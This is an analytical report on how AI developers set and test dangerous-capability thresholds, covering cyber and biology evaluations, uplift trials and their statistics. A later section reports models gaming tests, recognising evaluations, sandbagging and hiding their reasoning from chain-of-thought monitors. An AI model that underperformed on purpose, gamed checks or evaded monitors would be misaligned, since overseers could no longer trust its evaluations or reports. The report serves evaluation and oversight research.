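| Deaths per successful attempt | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 to 40,000 |

The result depends most on the number of deaths per successful attack, which is the input Larkfield knows least about. No terrorist group has ever caused an epidemic that killed thousands of people. The best guess of 10,000 might be the average of 99 attacks that kill 100 people each and one that kills a million, in which case almost all the expected harm comes from an unprecedented event. The number of attempts is almost as uncertain, because groups hide their plans and those that give up early leave no trace.

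The increase in the chance of success is the only input that Larkfield can study by testing its model or running experiments with people. Even if Larkfield established that the increase is exactly 2 percentage points, and the number of attempts were also known, the estimate would still range from 4 to 40,000 deaths a year.

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a company must run the calculation in reverse. If Larkfield will tolerate 100 extra deaths a year, its best guesses allow the model to raise the chance of success by 100 ÷ (2 × 10,000), or half a percentage point. If a success would kill a million people, the limit is 0.005 points, which no experiment could detect. If it would kill 100, the limit is 50 points, and Larkfield could release a model that helps terrorists a great deal. The same tolerance for risk can therefore justify almost any capability threshold, depending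 on the number of deaths assumed per success, which nobody can measure.

The formula also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model. If the model's help doubles the attempts from two to four, the expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and the extra deaths come to 1,000 rather than 400. Testing what the model can do would not reveal this increase in attempts.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, has done the most to turn this kind of sketch into a method. In late 2025 it published nine models of cyberattacks. Each one splits an attack into steps and estimates how an AI system with a given score on a hacking benchmark would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. SaferAI took the estimates from human experts, who revised their answers over several rounds, and from language models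 acting as experts. It then ran simulations that drew values at random from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure.

This calculation improves on a paragraph of prose because a critic who thinks the total is too high can find the step responsible and dispute it. Cyberattacks also suit the method unusually well, because they happen every day and many victims report their losses. But the link between a benchmark score and a criminal's chance of success is still expert opinion, and the simulation shows how uncertain the experts are but doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

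### xAI's precise numbers

xAI took a different route and attached cut-offs to benchmark scores. Besides the limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted requests, its August 2025 policy set one for honesty. A model should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. xAI used this score as a criterion for the risk of losing control of a model.

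If a rate of 1 in 20 meant that every request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who reworded a question 20 times would get at least one answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and after 45 tries the chance would be 90%. The same rate could also mean that the model always refuses 19 of the 20 questions and always answers the other one, in which case the danger would depend entirely on what that question was. xAI could also lower the rate, without making the model any safer, by adding questions that the model reliably refuses.

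xAI's cut-off for honesty is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. Perhaps half was a realistic target for models in 2025, but then the cut-off would reflect what models could achieve at the time. xAI's policy contains no threat model that explains why lying becomes intolerable at that rate.

The aviation limit of one in a billion is also partly a convention, but it applies to the failure itself, and engineers can compare it with the failure rates of parts and with decades of accident records. xAI's figures are limits on scores, and the policy gives no estimate of the harm to expect at those scores.

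Even an arbitrary number constrains a company, because a company that publishes a cut-off of 5% can't easily explain away a result of 8%. But outsiders have little reason to think that keeping to xAI's numbers would make anyone safe.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity as a common measure and published the company's figures, although they show competitors where it stands (Pachocki, 2026).

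Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average this over the whole text, and flip the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69 in natural logarithms. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99.

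Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

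A perplexity threshold has a clear advantage over one that comes from a threat model, because it doesn't depend on someone having thought of a particular disaster. Pachocki admits that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that come next. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which compute misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a comment in which a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

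Its biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praised the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picked out the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网科技,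 *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He wants developers to also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

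Companies' losses per token also can't be compared directly, because they divide text into tokens differently. Imagine two models that predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. One company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 1.0 per token. The other's splits it into 200 and reports 0.65. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and it is, since researchers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Agreeing on which text to test the models on may be harder, because OpenAI is unlikely to give its source code to competitors and a public text would soon end up in everyone's training data.

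On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, expanded the idea into a proposal for limits that change over time on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) noted that the post gave neither the first cut-off nor the evidence needed to pass. There is still no agreement on who would review the evidence or who could order a pause. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post with the same title, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

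That verdict is too harsh for a proposal that is a few days old and was presented as a starting point. But the proposal leaves out the difficult parts. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to stop and examine a model, but not to judge whether what they find is safe. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and Pachocki's range is extrapolated from recent progress rather than based on an estimate of harm.

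### How much is data and how much is judgement

The cybersecurity thresholds have the best evidence behind them, because attacks are common, investigators can study how they succeeded, and developers can test a model against realistic targets. There is less evidence for OpenAI's Critical level, which covers models that can break into many well-defended critical systems without human help, because analysts have no past cases showing what a criminal would do with such a model.

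For biological weapons, developers have data on how much a model helps, but almost none on how many people would use that help or how many would die. For self-improvement, a company can measure how fast its research is moving, so it may eventually know quite precisely whether it has passed a twofold or fivefold speedup. But the danger is that oversight will fail to keep up, and no data connects that failure to either number. Compute and perplexity are the easiest to measure and have the weakest connection to any particular harm.

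Developers answer that judgement is unavoidable. OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized." This is right as far as it goes, since good statistics on engineered pandemics would exist only after several had happened. Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chances of accidents that have never happened, but they can build up the estimate from the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI developers have few comparable measurements to work with.

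The defence justifies using judgement, but not keeping the details private. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, yet the framework gives no probability or range for any of the harms it describes, and no record of where the experts disagreed. The company could publish all of these without waiting for a disaster. Outsiders could then see whether a threshold reflects a 1% chance of catastrophe, which they might reasonably reject, or a 0.001% chance, which they might reasonably accept. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it, but for now the companies decide, mostly without stating a figure.

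## Tests of what models can do

Once a developer has set a threshold, its staff must find out whether a model has reached it. They do this mainly with capability evaluations, in which the model attempts a fixed set of tasks under controlled conditions and the staff score the results. Success is usually good evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have supplied poor tools or stopped too soon. This is a problem because developers usually rely on a model's failures when they decide to go ahead without stronger safeguards.

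### From tasks to a threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a typical test of hacking skill. The company and an outside partner wrote 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough to occupy an experienced professional. In each challenge, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. The model works through a harness (or scaffold), software that lets it run commands, write scripts, search the web and revise its plans. It gets 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and is counted as solving it if any attempt succeeds. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

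Each of these choices affects the score. For example, SRE-Bench asks a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). It fell well short because some tasks were beyond it, however often it tried. Extra attempts help most on tasks that a model can occasionally solve, and testers don't know in advance which ones those are.

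Results also depend on the scoring rule. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench combines five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while ExploitGym gives credit only for a complete attack that uses the intended flaw. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The tasks also differ, but a reader who saw only one of these scores could be badly misled.

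Refusals also complicate scoring, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may still know the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores for each of the four tests the company uses for its High threshold in biology. The second score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper limit.

| Test of laboratory knowledge | OpenAI's cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
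|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, Astra got the equivalent of 38 of 60 questions right and refused another 16, so whether it passed the cut-off depends on how the testers treat refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that wrote the virology questions, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That is reasonable if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused, but those may be the ones it would answer best.

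A cleaner solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework calls for. OpenAI used such a version for its harder biology tests, but removing a model's refusals evidently doesn't guarantee its best performance. On one test, which involves predicting how mutations affect a protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher figure.

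OpenAI sets its cut-offs in advance and calls them indicative thresholds. Three of the four in the table are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the unpublished procedures, the comparison group had only 12 people, so the cut-off depends heavily on how the best three or so performed that day. Crossing a cut-off isn't decisive, because the Safety Advisory Group also weighs other evidence and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. Astra crossed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

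### What 30 failures can rule out

A model that fails all of 30 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of almost one in ten. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Testers usually ask how large *p* could be before that result became surprising, say less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.095. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* failures and no successes, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*.

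A success rate of one in ten matters because an attacker can keep trying. Even a model with a true rate of 5% would fail all 30 attempts 21% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success, and for 0.1% they would need about 3,000. That many attempts is practical for a quiz question, but not for a task that takes a model a day.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that misreads the instructions will probably misread them every time, and if so, the testers learn little more from 30 failures than from one.

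The larger problem is that the limit applies only to the model as the testers set it up. If a poor harness gives the model a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 30 attempts will all fail 74% of the time. If a better harness raises the chance to 10%, 30 attempts will produce at least one success 96% of the time. The first team would probably clear the model and the second would flag it, though both tested the same one. No statistical analysis of the first team's results could have shown that a better harness would raise the success rate. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

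A model can also pass a test without showing the skill being tested, but testers can usually find out how it passed by reading the record of what it did. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the hard hacking challenges through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts read the records, judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted both as solved. In a protein test at OpenAI, some interim versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers each question had from a label in the software that contained "single_true".

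Astra scored zero on that protein test, while Sol, a weaker model overall, had scored 7.6%. The zero seems more likely to reflect a fault in the test, or in how Astra approached it, than a decline in OpenAI's models' ability in biology. OpenAI has retired the test.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal test results and expert opinions that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet comply, without waiting for proof that Astra had those capabilities.

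Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems, such as a fully updated web browser, have extra layers of protection. To confirm that Astra had reached this level, OpenAI needed to see it succeed against such targets.

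Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that score may partly reflect memory, because the benchmark consists of flaws that were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different published one, and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cut-off, and Astra scored 39.0%. The drop from 100% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the newer score appears to count only complete break-ins. More importantly, during the test Astra found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised from any public report.

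OpenAI's most direct evidence came from trials in which Astra attacked real software under the supervision of OpenAI's experts. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not offer Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself at once. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

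The experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the browser trial after a day. Many standard tests stop much sooner. In its tests of AI research skill, Google DeepMind divides a 32-hour budget into 16 two-hour attempts. This gives a model many fresh starts, but it would miss any ability that appears only after 29 hours of work.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical based on both the benchmarks and the expert trials. In August it had been unable to rule out that Astra had the ability, but by September it had seen Astra use it.

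An outside test supports most, but not all, of this finding. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database system and in a phone. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra broke into a browser's code, Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections.

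The hardest category contained only seven challenges. If those seven were a fair sample, a model that could defeat a third of such targets would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty, but its predictions are rough. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones. OpenAI may also have given the model more time or computing power, or chosen easier targets.

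The public evidence leaves some doubt about whether Astra meets the wording of the threshold. OpenAI has described successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters in a briefing that Astra could do this "across many well-protected systems". The two targets are among the most heavily defended programs in common use, so it is reasonable to expect success against others, but "many" is an extrapolation from the public evidence. OpenAI was still right to make the designation. If it is wrong, customers face stricter safeguards than necessary, but waiting for more successful attacks would have meant developing and possibly selling the model under weaker safeguards.

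### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind tries to detect dangerous abilities before a model fully develops them. For each critical capability level, it sets a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is called the safety buffer.

The buffer should be wider if models improve faster or the company tests them less often. The fictional Larkfield's threshold is control of 10 of its 40 simulated water utilities. If its models have never gained more than 4 utilities between assessments, Larkfield could set the alert at 6. A model that scores 5 should then still be below 10 at the next assessment. If progress doubles, that model could reach 13 by then, so Larkfield would have to either lower the alert to 2 or test twice as often.

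Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it is enough of an advance to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually with extra safeguards. If the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. A threshold that is reached much too early does need changing, but the company whose model reached it makes that decision, so outsiders need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change.

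The cyber alert first went off in 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a related model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. They solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, solved 11. Google DeepMind had expected to run out of hard challenges and was already working on a tougher set, in which the model must complete an entire multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

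Google DeepMind wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" its conclusion, but that word is too strong. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a score of zero would be compatible with the model succeeding at up to about 21% of such attacks. If the model tried each challenge only ten times, the lower end of the company's usual range, its true chance of solving any one of them could be as high as 26% per attempt, compared with about 1.5% if it tried 200 times.

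The critical level also concerns how much a model helps human attackers, so the model need not work alone. Google DeepMind's threat model is about reducing the cost of an attack, which a model could do by automating three of five stages and leaving the rest to a person. A score that counts only complete attacks would miss that. The company had its experts review the results and kept its cyber safeguards, which was sensible given how little a score of zero could prove.

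Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL). In such cases, it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards. Further analysis then ruled out that the model had reached that level. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not set off the alert, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on virology troubleshooting.

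Between the two results, Google DeepMind revised its framework to focus more on how much extra harm to expect in the real world and less on ability in isolation. This is a defensible improvement, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much use to a terrorist. But the alert appears to have stopped because the company changed the definition, and a reader who compared only the two results would think the newer model was less capable. Here too, Google DeepMind kept its safeguards as a precaution.

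Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents. Google DeepMind has since released more capable models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

### Tests that the newest models max out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so the benchmark could not measure how much more capable a later model was. OpenAI has retired both tests it used for the High cyber threshold, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. Google DeepMind dropped all its older hacking tests except the 50 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro then solved nearly all the hard challenges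 in that set.

Scores can also level off below 100% because of faults in the test. In SEC-bench Pro, where a model searches for flaws in large programs, OpenAI found that the public scoring software sometimes misjudged which flaw the model had found. This limited the score that even a highly skilled model could get. OpenAI reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer and added another AI agent to check the results, though an AI grader will also make some mistakes. OpenAI also dropped a test of AI research skill after a review found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

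Saturation makes it much harder to rule out that a model is dangerous. When scores were low, a developer could run a quick quiz and reasonably conclude that its model would not help someone trying to make a poison. Once every new model passes the quiz, the developer has to assume that its model could help or run a much slower test, such as a laboratory study with human participants.

Developers respond by writing harder tests, preferably with material that no model can have seen. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI now has four tests, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra stayed below the cut-off on all four. But harder tests tend to have less certain cut-offs. OpenAI could measure how well experts did on the older tests, but for the three new ones it relied mostly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting the cut-offs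 was difficult. The tasks are also only indirectly related to the danger, partly so that they are safe to run. One involves viruses that infect only bacteria. A low score on such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a model couldn't design a dangerous pathogen.

New tests can also be too hard at first. If every model scores zero, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the 13 new hacking challenges, the developer cannot tell whether the next model will also score zero or solve five. Giving partial credit for each completed stage would help. It would also help to run old and new tests together for a while, as OpenAI did when it reported results on two retired biology tests one last time.

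### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse to appear less capable. Researchers look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra showed so much awareness of being tested.

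OpenAI's main response was to make its tests look more like ordinary work by replaying records from Codex, as it does before internal deployment. Astra and Sol each completed the last step of 54,218 employee tasks in a simulated workspace. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, and Sol did so in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done, so Astra could sometimes distinguish the simulation from real work. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

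OpenAI's monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. Astra might still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so, and it writes out less of its reasoning than Sol did.

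Another OpenAI experiment showed that a model can behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system while a monitor read its chain of thought. When OpenAI didn't mention the monitor, it caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed some attacks. In some of them, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

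These rates all come from OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind measured a related ability in Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of 11 challenges that required it to understand its own situation and 1 of 4 that required stealth. The company concluded that the model was not capable enough at either to seriously undermine human control. Those tests are a year old, and the growing awareness in OpenAI's models suggests that such conclusions soon become outdated.

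Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the biggest threat to a capability test. When OpenAI asked Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then asked them to hide the sandbagging too. A monitor that read their chain of thought specifically to look for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and it caught none of Astra's on a set of programming tasks.

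OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's ability. Counting refusals as correct answers gives such a limit, because refusals are visible. This method doesn't work for sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one.

The possibility of sandbagging casts doubt only on the findings in Astra's favour, which were that it was below the Critical level in biology and, in September, below even the High level for AI self-improvement. Sandbagging can't have produced a false alarm about Astra's hacking ability, because a model cannot break into a hardened browser by holding back. One test behind the self-improvement finding asked Astra to track down 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and it tracked down 32. OpenAI's experiments show that Astra can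 conceal underperformance when asked to, which is different from doing it unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra did try, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

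## Experiments that measure how much a model helps people

Most biological thresholds are about whether a beginner would get further with a model than without it. A high score on a virology test shows that the model knows some virology, but not whether it would help a beginner. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the threshold in its policy was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The most direct way to test this is to compare how people do on a similar task with and without the model.

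### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group a model, and compare the results. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might pick the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the motivation caused a better result. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in results comes from the model or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger.

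The control group can usually use the internet but not AI, so researchers have to block AI summaries in search results. The other group often gets a model without its usual refusals, as in some automated tests.

Researchers often report the result as a ratio, such as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for these studies because the word doesn't specify the study's design or what was measured. An uplift of 2.5 might refer to essay marks in one trial and successful experiments in another.

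Anthropic uses automated tests mostly to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Once models pass these tests, the company needs evidence that the models actually help people, which typically requires a human trial. Human trials are much harder to run, and few companies had published any by 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

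### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In its trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53 to the control group's score, and people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, a ratio of 1.70. Anthropic had concluded in its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

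Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, and all the participants made critical errors. But Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule the threshold out, and its policy required it to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections, which it described as a precaution, and kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level.

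With the control group at 25%, this trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because even perfect scores in the other group would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two groups' scores, the maximum was 0.75. So Anthropic could have used the trial to clear the model, but hardly to confirm that it was dangerous.

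A score also doesn't measure a plan's chance of success, because a plan can earn 63% of the marks and still contain an error that makes it fail. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker evidence than real attempts would be, and said it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate what the trials imply for the real world.

### How much ten people can show

Suppose Larkfield recruits 20 volunteers with no hacking experience. Ten get its model and ten get only the internet, and each volunteer tries to take control of a simulated water utility. Five succeed with the model and two without it, so the group with the model succeeds 2.5 times as often.

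To find the uncertainty, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio. If *a* of *n* people succeed with the model and *b* of *n* without it, the standard error of the logarithm is roughly:

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n) = √(1/5 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On the original scale, that means dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.71), or about 4. The range therefore runs from 0.6, which would mean the model hinders people, to 10.

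The ratio itself also depends heavily on one or two people in the control group:

| Successes without the model | Successes with it | Ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 | 0.7 to 35 |
| 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 to 10 |
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 to 5.2 |

If Larkfield used Anthropic's thresholds, one volunteer performing worse than usual would change the model's rating from acceptable to significant additional risk. With 100 people in each group and success rates of 50% and 20%, the range would narrow to between 1.6 and 3.9, which still includes the 2.8 threshold.

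Anthropic's trial used graded scores, which give more information per person than pass or fail, so it was more precise than a pass-or-fail trial of the same size. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the group using Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. If the 13 points describe the spread between individual participants, and each group had ten people, the ratio has a 95% range of about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are the standard error of each average, the range is about 0.8 to 7.5. Both ranges include the 2.8 threshold, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

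Reflection, another AI developer, ran a small trial to estimate how much releasing its Beam model would add to existing risk. The trial compared how much Beam and a competing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. It also covered only one pathogen, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

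### Trials of newer Claude models

In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two failures, and nobody produced a complete one.

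In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, so the newer Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful. The difference probably reflects who took part, or that they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours of work. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures in five attempts without a human partner, about the same as the biologists who used it.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June with a defensive task, protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. In a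 September repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the specialists slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Both exercises suggest that the gap between specialists and generalists is small when both have the model. They don't measure uplift, because no team worked without the model. Anthropic reported that the June teams did in 16 hours what graders estimated would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. In a separate trial of Mythos 5 on catastrophic scenarios, five teams of three non-experts reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

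Anthropic has never confirmed with a trial that its models cross the threshold for helping novices, and in April 2026 it still found it "hard to be confident" either way. It applied the safeguards for that threshold as a precaution in 2025 and now applies them routinely. Claude Fable 5.2, the version of its newest model open to all users, has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and biomedical researchers can apply for access to a separate version. Attention has moved to the higher threshold, which concerns help for expert teams. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to expand its human trials to assess that threshold.

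### Eight weeks in a laboratory

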